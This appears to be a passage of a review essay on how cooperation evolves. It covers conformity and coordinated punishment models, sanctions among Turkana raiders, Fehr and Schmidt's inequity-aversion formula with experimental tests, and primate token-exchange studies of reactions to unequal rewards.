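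Conformity within this limit cannot sustain contributing on its own, because without punishment α would have to be above 0.5. It can sustain punishing much more easily. When nearly everyone contributes and punishes, people free ride only by accident. Someone who refuses to punish these accidents gains only a little, and a weak tendency to follow the majority is enough to outweigh that gain. The α required is roughly the error rate multiplied by the payoff lost by punishing and divided by the payoff lost by being punished. If people err one time in a hundred, and being punished reduces someone's payoff three times as much as punishing does, α has to be above about 0.003.

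Henrich and Boyd then added further stages, at which people punish those who failed to punish at the stage before. Punishment is needed less often at each stage, because one person has to make a mistake and then somebody else has to fail to punish it. The α required is multiplied at each stage by the group's size times the error rate. In a group of 50 with the same error rate, it halves each time, to about 0.0017 at the second stage and 0.0008 at the third. However weak conformity is, it is strong enough at some stage to keep people punishing. They then punish anyone who fails to punish at the stage below, which makes punishing worthwhile there too, and this continues down the stages until contributing is also worthwhile.

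Extra stages help only if the factor is below 1. In the earlier example of fifty people who each fail to contribute one time in fifty, the factor is exactly 1, so the second stage requires about as much conformity as the first. For the factor to be below 1 in a group of 1,000, people would have to err less than once in 1,000 occasions.

Conformity can also sustain cooperation when punishment alone is too mild to deter free riding. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why Americans pay more tax than fear of penalties would explain, and why people bother to vote. A group that cooperates with little punishment would compete well with other groups, because it wastes fewer resources on punishment.

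In this model, conformity leads people to act against their own interest. Henrich and Boyd think it survives because people cannot easily distinguish a cooperative dilemma from the many problems where following the majority helps. This explanation is more plausible when conforming requires only a small sacrifice. A man has less reason to question a custom of helping to punish the occasional coward than a custom of risking his own life, and the model needs conformity mainly to sustain punishment. But universal free riding without punishment is also stable in the model, so Henrich and Boyd again rely on competition between groups to explain why cooperation is common.

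### Punishing together

Neither model explains how punishers become common in the first group. A lone punisher among free riders bears nearly the full handicap and barely affects anyone's behaviour. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss one solution, a model by Hauert and colleagues in which some people opt out of the joint activity and do something alone instead. Opting out spreads when everyone is free riding, because there is nothing to share. Cooperators who punish can then spread among the people who have opted out. This could work for a hunting party, because the hunters can keep their catch from anyone who stayed at home. It is less suited to defending a village, because people who take no part are still protected.

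*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) attributes the difficulty to the assumption that punishers act alone and automatically. Ethnographers describe people gossiping about an offender first, then punishing him together once most of the group agrees that he deserves it. In the paper's model, groups of 18 people meet for an average of 25 rounds. At the start, each punisher sacrifices some of his payoff to signal that he is willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers contribute and jointly punish anyone who does not. If too few signal, they free ride like everyone else and do not punish, so a rare punisher usually loses only the payoff he sacrificed to signal.

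Punishing a free rider also becomes cheaper as more people join in, because the cost to each punisher falls with the square of their number. If one person would pay 16 tokens, four people would pay 1 token each, or 4 in total.

A punisher gains only when the group has exactly as many punishers as it needs, because cooperation then depends on him. If there are fewer, he sacrifices something to send a signal that has no effect, and if there are more, the others would have enforced cooperation without him. Punishers spread until groups with exactly the right number become too rare for them to spread further, and they then coexist with people who do not punish. If groups form at random, the two types then do equally well on average, so punishing is no longer a sacrifice.

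Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also modeled second-order free riders, who contribute when there are enough punishers but never punish. These free riders replaced the ordinary ones and left punishers about as common as before. A group with too few punishers still loses the benefits of cooperation, so a person still gains by punishing when the group would otherwise be one punisher short.

Rare punishers could not spread when group members were unrelated. They could spread when relatedness was 0.07, a rough estimate for foraging groups, provided contributions produced four times what contributors gave up and no more than four punishers were needed. When four punishers were needed in a group of 18, groups obtained about two-thirds of the gains available when more were needed. If contributions produced only twice what contributors gave up, relatedness of 0.07 was not enough for punishers to spread.

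The model has no competition between cultural groups. People inherit their strategies, and kinship helps punishers first become established. The model therefore supports Boyd and Richerson's view that punishment can keep people cooperating, but weakens the case that punishment needs cultural group selection to spread. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without selection between groups.

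Free riders in the 2010 model also never retaliate. If they can punish cooperators, coordinated punishment no longer spreads, according to *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014). Free riders are the larger side at the beginning, so strength in numbers helps them.

Experiments give some support to the emphasis on coordination. When players punish separately, as in most laboratory games, the punishers and their targets often lose more in total than the group gains from the extra cooperation. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles cite experiments in which punishment often left the group better off when players could communicate or coordinate. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that players could coordinate without discussion by leaving the punishing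 to the strongest member of the group, even when it left that person worse off. This differs from the coordination in the 2010 model, in which many people share the burden of punishing.

Costly punishment can also become established over successive groups of players. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes four lineages of ten-person groups in which punishing cost one cent. In all four, players punished less at first, but punishment later became established. In the first of the two experiments, groups that could punish for free earned less than groups that had to pay a cent to punish, partly because they punished too much.

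### Sanctions among Turkana raiders

The Turkana are nomadic herders in northern Kenya with no central political authority. Several hundred men at a time raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, examined a representative sample of 88 recent raids. The men in a raiding party were generally not relatives or everyday companions, and each faced a substantial risk of being killed, which Mathew later estimated at 1 per cent per raid.

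Some men desert or hang back, and the community has their age-mates punish them with beatings and fines. Age-mates are men born within four to seven years of one another who herd and raid together. Mathew and Boyd add that the norms of warfare benefit the whole Turkana population of about half a million, at the expense of smaller groups within it. This matches the theory, in which each competing group was a people with a common language.

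The Turkana therefore cooperate in large numbers without a state, and they punish men who shirk. It is harder to show that the other men fight because of the punishment. According to a grant summary on Grantome, Mathew set out to compare four explanations: fear of punishment, a reputation for cooperating, showing off to potential mates, and helping relatives. Mathew and Boyd conclude only that punishment sustains the raids "at least in part". Their evidence comes from herders visiting a town near the ethnic border, where Mathew worked because the risk of raids in the surrounding settlements was high, according to the study's supporting information.

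The punishers may not be making a sacrifice either. A coward endangers the men beside him, so age-mates who beat him may be protecting themselves on the next raid. That would fit the 2010 model, in which punishers can gain by punishing, better than the 2003 model, in which punishers always do worse than contributors who don't punish.

Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, asked Turkana adults about imaginary warriors who saw a comrade behave like a coward. Her questions included whether they would criticise, punish or refuse to help the warrior. Participants were more likely to disapprove of a warrior who did not punish the coward than of one who punished him appropriately. They disapproved even more of a warrior who punished too severely or punished an innocent man, and many thought it wrong to punish alone without consulting others.

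These answers are evidence of a norm against second-order free riding, which Henrich and Boyd's model requires. But nobody reported a real case of people directly punishing a second-order free rider. Mathew suggests that such cases may be rare or hard to detect, or that milder consequences may be enough. The model also implies that such cases should be rare, since somebody first has to shirk and somebody else then has to fail to punish him. Their absence is therefore weak evidence against the model, but the evidence for the higher stages of punishment is still largely what people say about fictional warriors.

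The disapproval of solitary punishers fits the 2010 model better than the earlier ones, in which each person punishes independently. But people in the 2010 model punish together because each punisher loses less that way, whereas Mathew thinks the Turkana do so because collective agreement makes the punishment legitimate.

The Turkana enforce norms about adultery in a similar way. Members of the husband's clan may beat the offender and seize his animals, and people disapprove of a husband who does nothing. Mathew finds the resemblance odd, because adultery is a dispute between two men rather than free riding on a group. She suggests that the clan may feel wronged because its members helped pay for the marriage. Boyd and Richerson's 1992 result makes the resemblance less surprising, since people who are used to enforcing a rule against cowardice can enforce other rules in the same way.

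### Is costly punishment rare in small societies?

Evidence from other small societies supports the models less. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* summarises Singh and Garfield's study of 444 transgressions among the Mentawai, horticulturalists in Indonesia, which found no evidence that third parties punished offenders. Victims and other aggrieved people were more likely to demand punishment, and third parties often mediated. In a study of 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, Wiessner found that third parties often played important roles, but the courts' main purpose was to restore relationships.

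Raiding elsewhere is often voluntary. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, men in the most common kind of small-scale warfare are free to refuse to join a raid or to drop out before it happens, and often do. A few enthusiasts do much of the fighting. Of 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60 per cent had taken part in only one, while one man had taken part in 16. Successful raiders can gain status and goods, which may attract enough men without any threat of punishment for those who stay at home.

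In *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, Bowles, Boyd and colleagues reply that people in small societies without formal coercive institutions do discipline free riders, often at some loss to themselves, and that cooperation depends on it. Another answer comes from the models, in which effective punishment leaves few free riders to punish. A visitor could therefore spend a year in a village where everyone fears punishment without ever seeing it.

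Cases in which people openly shirk and nobody objects are better evidence against the theory. The men who drop out of small raids come close to this, which suggests that small raids can do without punishment. Boyd and Richerson cite an estimate that self-interested punishment stops working at about three dozen fighters, and Turkana raiding parties are roughly ten times that size. Small raids may need only volunteers while large ones need sanctions, but testing that would require records as detailed as Mathew's from other peoples who fight in large numbers without a state.

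## Inequity aversion as a human motive

Boyd and his colleagues modelled punishment as a habit that people inherit or learn, which leaves open why anyone would want to punish. One possible motive is a dislike of getting less than others. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) expressed this dislike as a formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, and economists have since used the formula to predict who will contribute, refuse offers or punish.

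### Disliking less and disliking more

Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people care only about their own payoff, while others also compare it with the payoffs of the people they are playing with. Disadvantageous inequity aversion is objecting to getting less than a partner, and α (alpha) measures its strength. Advantageous inequity aversion is objecting to getting more than a partner, and β (beta) measures that. In a group of *n*, the utility of player *i*, who receives *xᵢ*, is

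*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0)

The first sum adds up how far she is behind each player who has more, and the second adds up how far she is ahead of each player who has less. Dividing by *n* − 1 averages these gaps over the other players, so inequity does not matter more just because the group is larger. She does not care about gaps between other players.

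Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1. With a β of 0.5, the richer of two players is indifferent between keeping a token and giving it to the other. With a β of 1, she would throw a token away just to shrink her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with an α of 4 who is behind would give up a token to reduce her partner's payoff by 1.25 tokens.

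In the ultimatum game, accepting 4 tokens out of 20 leaves the responder 12 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 4 − 12α to her and refusing is worth nothing. She refuses if α is above one-third. A responder with an α of 0.5 refuses anything below a quarter of the sum, and one with an α of 4 refuses anything below four-ninths. Fehr and Schmidt inferred α from the offers people had refused in earlier experiments, putting it at 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for 30 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and 4 for 10 per cent. They inferred β from the offers people had made, putting it at 0 for 30 per cent, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0.6 for 40 per cent.

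### One selfish player is enough

Suppose the other three players in the four-player public goods game each give all 20 of their tokens. If the fourth gives hers too, everyone ends up with 32, with no inequity. If she keeps them, she ends up with 44, which is 20 more than each of the others, so the outcome is worth 44 − 20β to her. She therefore gives only if β is at least 0.6. In general, when everyone else gives, a player is willing to give too if *a* + β is at least 1, where *a* is the amount a player gets back from each token she contributes, here 0.4.

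Now suppose that one of the other three is selfish and keeps his tokens. If she gives, she has 24, which is 20 less than he has, and the outcome is worth 24 − 6.7α to her. If she also keeps her tokens, she has 36, the same as him and 20 more than each of the two remaining contributors, and the outcome is worth 36 − 13.3β. Giving is better only if β is at least 0.9 + α/2. Since α is at least as large as β, β would have to be at least 1.8, and nobody's β is that high. The two remaining contributors face the same choice, so a single selfish player is enough to stop everyone from giving.

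Fehr and Schmidt prove this for any group. If *k* players have *a* + β below 1, and *k*/(*n* − 1) is greater than *a*/2, nobody contributes. By their estimate of β, only 2.56 per cent of randomly chosen groups of four would contain no such player. They report that 73 per cent of players gave nothing in the final round of earlier experiments without punishment. This only weakly supports the formula, because assuming that everyone is selfish leads to much the same prediction.

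In a group of fifty with the same multiplier, a contributed token returns only 0.032 of a token to the giver, so β would have to be at least 0.968 even if everyone else contributed. A dislike of being ahead therefore cannot sustain contributions to such a public good in a large group.

The same people may act fairly in one game and selfishly in another. When several responders compete for a single offer, a responder who refuses a low offer does not prevent an unequal outcome, because another responder will accept it. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, five responders competed, and by the final round 71 per cent of players accepted an offer of nothing.

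### When dislike of getting less restores contributions

If players can punish after seeing what everyone gave, a high α supports cooperation instead of undermining it. Let *c* be what a punisher pays to take one token from somebody else. Fehr and Schmidt show that everyone can end up contributing, even if the other players are entirely selfish, when *m* of the players have *a* + β of at least 1 and also satisfy

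*c* < α / [(*n* − 1)(1 + α) − (*m* − 1)(α + β)]

They call these players "conditionally cooperative enforcers", because they contribute if others do and are upset enough by free riders to punish them.

Suppose the four-player game has one enforcer and *c* is 0.2. If one player free rides, he has 44 tokens and the three contributors have 24 each. The enforcer pays 5 tokens to take 25 from the free rider, which leaves each of them with 19. The free rider would have had 32 if he had contributed, so the threat is enough to make him contribute if he believes it.

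The free rider should believe the threat of punishment only if the enforcer's α, her aversion to being behind, is above 1.5. Punishing him removes her 20-token disadvantage to him, but it also puts her 5 tokens behind each of the two contributors who left the punishing to her, and she dislikes falling behind these second-order free riders too. If two enforcers share the cost, an α above 0.8 is enough when their β, their aversion to being ahead, is 0.6.

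Whether a lone enforcer punishes a free rider depends on the price of punishment as well as on her α. If she must spend one token to take three from the free rider, she will never punish in a group of four, however high her α. Each token she spends brings her two closer to the free rider but puts her one further behind each of the other two contributors, so her total disadvantage stays the same and she is a token poorer. In a group of fifty, she would punish only if taking a token cost her less than 1/49 of a token. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high α, but even that person would not punish alone unless the price were below this limit.

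Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61 per cent of random groups of four would meet their condition. In a 1996 experiment by Fehr and the economist Simon Gächter, about 80 per cent of players contributed everything in the final round when they could punish, but most of the same people contributed little or nothing when they could not. If everyone were selfish, this difference would not arise, because a selfish player never pays to punish.

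The formula does not determine how much people will contribute, because the same threat can hold everyone to 20 tokens, to 5 or to none. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on 20 because it is the obvious choice that is best for all of them. Boyd and Richerson instead rely on competition between groups to select a useful norm.

### Why people pay to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punish free riders heavily even when punishing is costly and brings them no material benefit. The further a player falls below what the group gives, the more the others punish that player. In later experiments, Fehr and Gächter regrouped the players after every round so that a punisher never met the same free rider again. Cooperation still flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not, and players said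 that free riders made them angry.

This is altruistic punishment, but it does not show why people punish. A free rider breaks a rule, imposes a loss on the others and ends up richer than they are, and any of these might anger them.

In *Egalitarian motives in humans*, Dawes, Fowler and colleagues (2007) removed the first two. They put 120 students in groups of four and gave them random incomes, so nobody had done anything to deserve punishment. Each student saw what the others had received and could then pay one unit of money to lower or raise another's income by three. They played five rounds and were never grouped with the same person twice.

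Of the 120 students, 68 per cent lowered somebody's income at least once and 74 per cent raised somebody's. Students who had received at least ten units more than their group's average were sent 8.9 negative tokens on average, which reduced their income, compared with 1.6 for those at least ten units below it. The richer students were sent 4 positive tokens on average, which raised their income, and the poorer students 11.1. Students who said they would feel annoyed or angry at a much richer member of their group spent 26 per cent more on reducing high incomes and 70 per cent more on raising low ones than students who said they would not.

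People will therefore pay to reduce inequality that is nobody's fault. But Fehr and Schmidt's exact formula does not fit all of this behaviour. It cost one unit to lower someone's income by three. Under the formula, a lone enforcer in a group of four never punishes at that price, and for the same reason the poorest member of a group should never have paid to lower anyone's income. Yet the poorest spent 96 per cent more on this than the richest did, perhaps because they compared themselves mainly with the richest person rather than with everybody. In that case an α above 0.5 would be enough to make them pay, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that people may compare themselves with whoever stands out.

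The motive also seems to affect behavior in public goods games. Johnson, Fowler and colleagues (2009) had the same people play both kinds of game, and those who reduced high random incomes were also more likely to punish free riders.

In *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, Raihani and McAuliffe (2012) ran the complementary test, in which victims always lost the same amount but did not always end up with less than the person who took the money. They recruited 560 people online and paired them. One player in each pair began with 70 cents, and the other could take 20 cents of it. The first player could then pay 10 cents to reduce the other's money by 30 cents.

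| Taker starts with | Victim after the theft | Taker after the theft | Did theft make punishment more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 50 cents | 30 cents | No |
| 30 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents | No |
| 70 cents | 50 cents | 90 cents | Yes |

Theft made victims more likely to punish only when it left the taker richer than they were. The formula implies this, since a victim with 50 cents facing a taker with 90 punishes if her α is above 0.5, while a victim with at least as much money as the taker never does. But there were only about 47 potential victims for each combination of starting money and theft, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the loss itself. Neither inequity aversion nor revenge for a loss explains why almost 12 per cent of players paid to punish a partner who had taken nothing, since none of them had less money than their partner.

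*Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion. Marczyk's participants did not reliably punish inequality when nobody had inflicted a cost on others, and he argues that people respond mainly to the cost and only secondarily to inequality. Most of the evidence is less favourable to this view. The review *Punishment* cites nine publications, including the three by Dawes, Johnson, Raihani and their co-authors, in which people were at least as sensitive to inequity as to losses. Having less than others is probably a motive for punishment in its own right, but Marczyk's result makes it unlikely to be the only one.

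### How strong the two dislikes are

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles, most of them based on experiments with students.

| | Pooled average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| α, dislike of getting less | 0.467 | 0.302 to 0.642 |
| β, dislike of getting more | 0.331 | 0.266 to 0.396 |

Someone with these values would reject an offer of 4 tokens out of 20 in the ultimatum game but accept 5. In the public goods game without punishment, she would free ride even if everyone else contributed, because she would value keeping her tokens at 37.4 and contributing them at only 32. Inequity aversion of average strength would therefore lead people to reject a very unequal offer, but it would not alone make them contribute.

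The estimates vary widely around these averages, both between people and between studies. About 40 per cent of the estimates of α were zero or negative. β was at least as large as α in 83 of the 140 cases where researchers estimated both parameters, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. This hardly affects their argument about the single selfish player, because even someone with an α of 0 would need a β of 0.9 to keep giving alongside that player.

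Nunnari and Pozzi's more important finding is that α and β are almost uncorrelated. An enforcer needs a high value of both. Fehr and Schmidt's figure of 61 per cent of groups, calculated with *c* at 0.2, holds if the people with the highest β also have the highest α. If the two are independent, the same calculation gives only about 24 per cent. This makes it harder for inequity aversion alone to explain why about 80 per cent of players contributed everything. They may also have been following a norm, or expecting others to follow one.

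### Intentions

The formula contains only payoffs, but people also care why someone left them with less. Fehr and Schmidt concede this and reply that people usually judge an intention by how unequal an outcome it produces, so someone who punishes meanness will often behave just like someone who dislikes having less than others. On this reading, α measures both motives together.

Nunnari and Pozzi found that the average estimate of α was 0.63 in games where the other player's choices affected the outcome, but only 0.12 when one person chose between ways of dividing money. The gap suggests that much of the α estimated in games reflects a reaction to how the other player behaved, because if α measured only a dislike of getting less, it should be about the same in both settings.

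*An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes that people refuse low offers much less often when they believe that a computer made them. This is a popular piece of evidence on intentions, but it is less informative than it looks, because a computer has neither intentions nor any use for the money, so a responder who accepts its low offer does not end up behind anyone.

Given this objection, a value of α from one situation may not apply in another. But the objection does not rule out a dislike of inequity, because students in the experiment by Dawes and colleagues paid to level incomes even though a random draw had set them.

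### Refusals that widen the gap

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. If she accepts 4 tokens out of 20, she ends up 12 behind the proposer. If she refuses, she gets nothing and ends up 16 behind. Inequity aversion therefore gives her a further reason to accept, and nobody with a positive α should ever refuse. However, *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* reports that the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues found such refusals, which may be a way of declining to take part in something unfair.

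Responders seem to refuse few unfair offers when refusing would not reduce what the proposer gets. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports that responders refused 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game. The proposers did not know which game they were playing, so the offers were similar. If the 6.5 per cent reflects pride or protest, the same motive could account for about a fifth of the refusals in the ultimatum game. The rest depend on the responder being able to reduce what the proposer gets. Inequity aversion and norm enforcement would explain those refusals equally well, so the impunity game does not settle which of them explains the ultimatum game.

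### Confusion

The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West have argued that much apparent generosity in public goods games is a mistake, because some players do not realise that they would earn more by keeping their tokens. In their view, contributions decline as these players learn this, rather than because generous players retaliate against free riders.

These explanations are hard to separate in most experiments because players see both what the others gave and what they themselves earned. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 Swiss participants and concluded that learning was the more important explanation.

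Estimates of how many players are confused depend on how researchers ask. Wang and colleagues made participants answer a quiz correctly before playing, and reported that only 2.5 to 4 per cent misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 per cent of players in Wang's second experiment passed the quiz but still gave a wrong answer to the question Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used.

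The dispute continues. In their review *Social Preferences* (2025), Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind. Even if they are right, contributions in the early rounds of a public goods game are poor evidence for this, because a confused player and a fair-minded one may give the same amount.

The objection weakens Fehr and Schmidt's formula less than the general idea that people give out of fairness, because Fehr and Schmidt tested the formula mainly against final rounds, when players had had time to learn and most gave nothing. Confusion is also a less convincing explanation of punishment than of giving, because players can easily see that paying a token to take three from a stranger leaves them with less. The students in the random-income experiment had to answer test questions correctly before they could start, and they were still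 paying to change one another's incomes in the fifth round.

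## Inequity aversion as a safeguard of partnerships in animals

Fehr and Schmidt's formula measures how strongly people dislike getting less than a partner, but it does not explain why they dislike it. Someone who turns down 4 tokens because a stranger would get 16 ends up 4 tokens worse off. If animals without norms or language do something similar, the dislike is probably older than human ideas of fairness, and it may have benefited the individuals who felt it.

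Brosnan proposed in 2011 that inequity aversion benefits animals by protecting them from bad partners. An animal that notices its partner getting more has a reason to look for a better one. On this hypothesis, inequity aversion evolved alongside cooperation between animals that are neither relatives nor mates, because those partnerships are the easiest to leave.

### Why a smaller share is a reason to leave

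Suppose two animals hunt together and bring in ten pieces of food a day. One takes seven and leaves three for the other. The second animal does better with three pieces than with none, but if a typical partner would leave her five, she loses two pieces a day by staying. She can detect this loss by seeing that her partner took seven, but not from her own share alone, because three pieces could also be an equal share of six.

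Leaving benefits her only if the better share makes up for the food she loses while searching. If she eats nothing during the four days it takes to find a new partner, she loses twelve pieces and needs six days of fairer sharing to recover them. The new partner might also be generous but hunt badly, and leave her only two pieces. Brosnan therefore expects animals to react weakly to inequity, or not at all, when they would lose a lot by leaving. Parents who need each other to raise their young are one example. Relatives are another, because food eaten by an animal's kin also helps pass on the genes it shares with them.

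An animal can follow this rule without understanding it. It only has to recognise its partners and become frustrated enough to go elsewhere. *The interplay of cognition and cooperation* (Brosnan, Salwiczek and Bshary, 2010) shows, with examples from paper wasps, burying beetles and lobsters, that recognition does not take a large brain. Brosnan thinks cooperation probably came before inequity aversion. An animal that cooperates only occasionally loses little to a greedy partner, but one that depends on cooperation needs a way to limit its losses.

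In this account, an animal that cannot easily replace its partner may instead use punishment to try to change the partner's behaviour. However, in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, Brosnan (2023) finds very little evidence that animals punish, and she suspects that many cannot control a partner. Their only practical response is partner choice, which means staying with partners that treat them well and leaving those that do not.

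### The token-exchange test

In 2003 Brosnan and the primatologist Frans de Waal published the first experiment to test whether animals judge a reward by what others receive. They worked with brown capuchins, small South American monkeys that like cucumber but much prefer grapes. Two members of the same group sat side by side. Each in turn handed a token back to the experimenter and received a piece of food while the other watched. The experimenters counted how often a monkey refused to return the token or accept the food.

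This experiment and later versions of it compare several conditions:

| Condition | What the subject gets | What the partner gets | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | Cucumber for a token | Cucumber for a token | How often she refuses cucumber anyway |
| Unequal pay | Cucumber for a token | Grape for a token | Her reaction to getting less |
| Grapes without a partner | Cucumber for a token | No partner; grapes pile up in the empty enclosure | Her reaction to grapes she cannot have |
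| Grapes shown to both | Sees a grape, then gets cucumber for a token | The same | The same, with a companion present |
| Gifts | Cucumber for nothing | Grape for nothing | Whether the task matters |

The capuchins refused more often when the partner received a grape than when both received cucumber. Psychologists have known for almost a century that an animal expecting a good reward may reject a worse one, even when it is alone, so a capuchin that keeps seeing grapes might refuse cucumber out of disappointment. The controls test for this possibility. In the 2003 study, grapes piling up in the empty enclosure had no strong effect. Because a monkey sitting alone may be uneasy, Brosnan later kept the pair together and showed both animals a grape before each exchange, and again found no strong effect. She concludes that the subjects reacted to the partner's reward, although other researchers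 still favour disappointment as the explanation.

A refusal in this test, as in the impunity game, takes nothing from the partner and leaves the monkey even further behind, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain it. Brosnan's hypothesis can explain it as the first step in leaving a partnership, which means less food now but more later. In the wild, a protest might also persuade the partner to share more.

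But the partner in this test has done nothing wrong. The experimenter decides who gets the grape, and the monkeys take turns instead of working together. Brosnan answers that when an animal ends up with less just after dealing with a partner, the cause is usually something the partner did, so a reaction that ignores the cause would be right most of the time in the wild. This is plausible, but it means that the standard test triggers the reaction in a situation where the partner isn't to blame, and doesn't show whether the reaction protects partnerships.

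### Working for the reward

After the 2003 study, several teams gave capuchins or chimpanzees unequal food without asking for a token in exchange, and the animals accepted the worse food. The teams had used different animals and procedures, so Brosnan and her colleagues tested both gifts and exchanges in the same experiments. Their subjects took part less often when a partner received a better reward for the same task, but never refused an unequal gift.

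Brosnan offers two explanations. Captive primates may expect unequal gifts, because keepers feed them every day and high-ranking animals often get the best food. Alternatively, working side by side may feel enough like cooperation to make an unequal result matter. Only the second explanation supports her hypothesis, and these experiments cannot distinguish between them.

Brosnan reports that primates do not object when a partner works less for the same food, as animals might if they expected a fair return on joint work. They are no more likely to refuse when the partner has fewer tokens to exchange, or none, or when only they have to wait for their food. She suggests that an animal can see what its partner receives but cannot easily judge whether the procedure was fair.

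The test can also miss inequity aversion, because it detects only animals upset enough to give up food. Young children complain about a smaller reward but still accept it. Dogs also accept one, but afterwards spend less time with the experimenter and with the other dog. An animal that keeps eating may therefore have noticed the difference, so a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one.

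### When the partner decides

Experiments in which the animals divide the rewards themselves come closer to the situation in Brosnan's hypothesis. She published one with Cassiopeia Freeman and de Waal in 2006. Two capuchins had to pull in a tray together and could choose who worked on which side. Both sides held the same food on some trials, but on others one side held a grape, so the monkeys' choice of sides also determined who got it.

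The partner's behaviour reduced cooperation, but unequal rewards in themselves did not. Pairs in which one monkey consistently took the better reward succeeded at little more than a third of the rate of pairs that took turns. They also did worse when both rewards were the same, so the disadvantaged monkeys seem to have been responding to how their partner had behaved in earlier trials.

Even the monkey that took the grapes got fewer than it would have by taking turns. For example, if a pair that takes turns succeeds on 90 trials, with one grape per trial, each monkey gets 45 grapes. If a pair in which the dominant monkey takes every grape succeeds on only about 30, that monkey gets 30 and its partner gets none. Taking every grape benefits the dominant monkey only if its partner keeps working at more than half the usual rate.

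The result is a correlation, as Brosnan acknowledges. The experimenters did not decide which monkeys would be greedy, and pairs that got on badly may have both shared less and cooperated less. But other experiments with capuchins support her interpretation. From the first trial, the monkeys were much less willing to pull in a tray when both rewards were in the middle, where a dominant partner could grab them, than when the rewards were at opposite ends. Capuchins also shared more food with a partner whose help they had needed to get it, and helpers who received nothing helped less often afterwards.

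Chimpanzees distinguish between an unequal result and a theft. In an experiment by Jensen, Call and Tomasello, a chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table and deprive another of the food on it. Chimpanzees did so more often when the other had taken the food from them than when the experimenter had moved it to the other's side, although they ended up without food either way. In Raihani and McAuliffe's experiment with humans, by contrast, theft provoked more punishment only when it left the thief richer than the victim. The chimpanzee result supports the idea that animals keep track of how partners treat them, but suggests that getting less is only part of what they object to.

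Ravens behave similarly. In *Tolerance and reward equity predict cooperation in ravens (Corvus corax)*, Massen, Ritter and Bugnyar (2015) gave nine birds a task in which two had to pull a string together. Pairs that tolerated each other well succeeded more often, and birds stopped cooperating with a partner that cheated them of their reward. Yet the ravens did not seem to pay attention to what their partner was doing while they pulled, so they could respond to being cheated without much understanding of how they had cooperated.

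### Which species react

If inequity aversion protects partnerships, it should be common in species that often cooperate with non-relatives and rare in species that do not. By 2014, researchers had tested enough primate species with a task to compare them roughly.

| Primate | Cooperation in the wild | Reaction to getting less |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Hunts in groups, forms coalitions, shares food | Found in three of four token-exchange studies |
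| Brown capuchin | Shares food, gives support in fights, mobs predators | Found in four of six studies |
| Long-tailed and rhesus macaques | Form alliances to gain and keep rank | Found in one study of each |
| Bonobo | Shares food, forms female alliances | Uncertain; refusals rose from about 10 to 20 per cent, which could be chance |
| Orangutan | Mostly solitary, cooperates little | Not found in two studies |
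| Squirrel monkey | Lives in large groups, cooperates in few situations | Not found in two studies |
| Tamarin, marmoset and owl monkey | Both parents raise the young | Not found in one study of each |

The squirrel monkey is the most useful comparison with the capuchin. It belongs to the same family, lives in some of the same forests and forms even larger groups, but it cooperates much less. It does not show the reaction, which suggests that group living is not enough to produce it. Orangutans also lack the reaction, although they do about as well as other great apes on cognitive tasks and at exchanging tokens, so intelligence does not seem to be enough either. Brosnan thinks that the reaction evolved separately in several cooperative lineages, or that less cooperative species lost it after inheriting it from a common ancestor.

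Results from other animals are broadly similar. Dogs, which descend from cooperative hunters, stop offering a paw if they get nothing while another dog gets food for it, but they continue if they only get worse food. Crows and ravens have also reacted to inequity in exchange tests. But *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition* (Jelbert, Singh and colleagues, 2015) reports no sensitivity to inequity in that species, which is famous for making tools. The crows could solve a joint task by drawing on earlier experience, without understanding why they needed a partner.

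This comparison is suggestive, but it is based on little data. The reaction has perhaps three separate origins, in capuchins, macaques and the African apes, and several of the negative results come from a single study. Almost all of the positive results come from experiments in which the animals sat close together, which they did not do in one of the two orangutan studies or in the chimpanzee study that found no reaction. Individuals of the same species also differ a great deal. Rank, sex and personality each affected the reaction in some studies, but none did so consistently.

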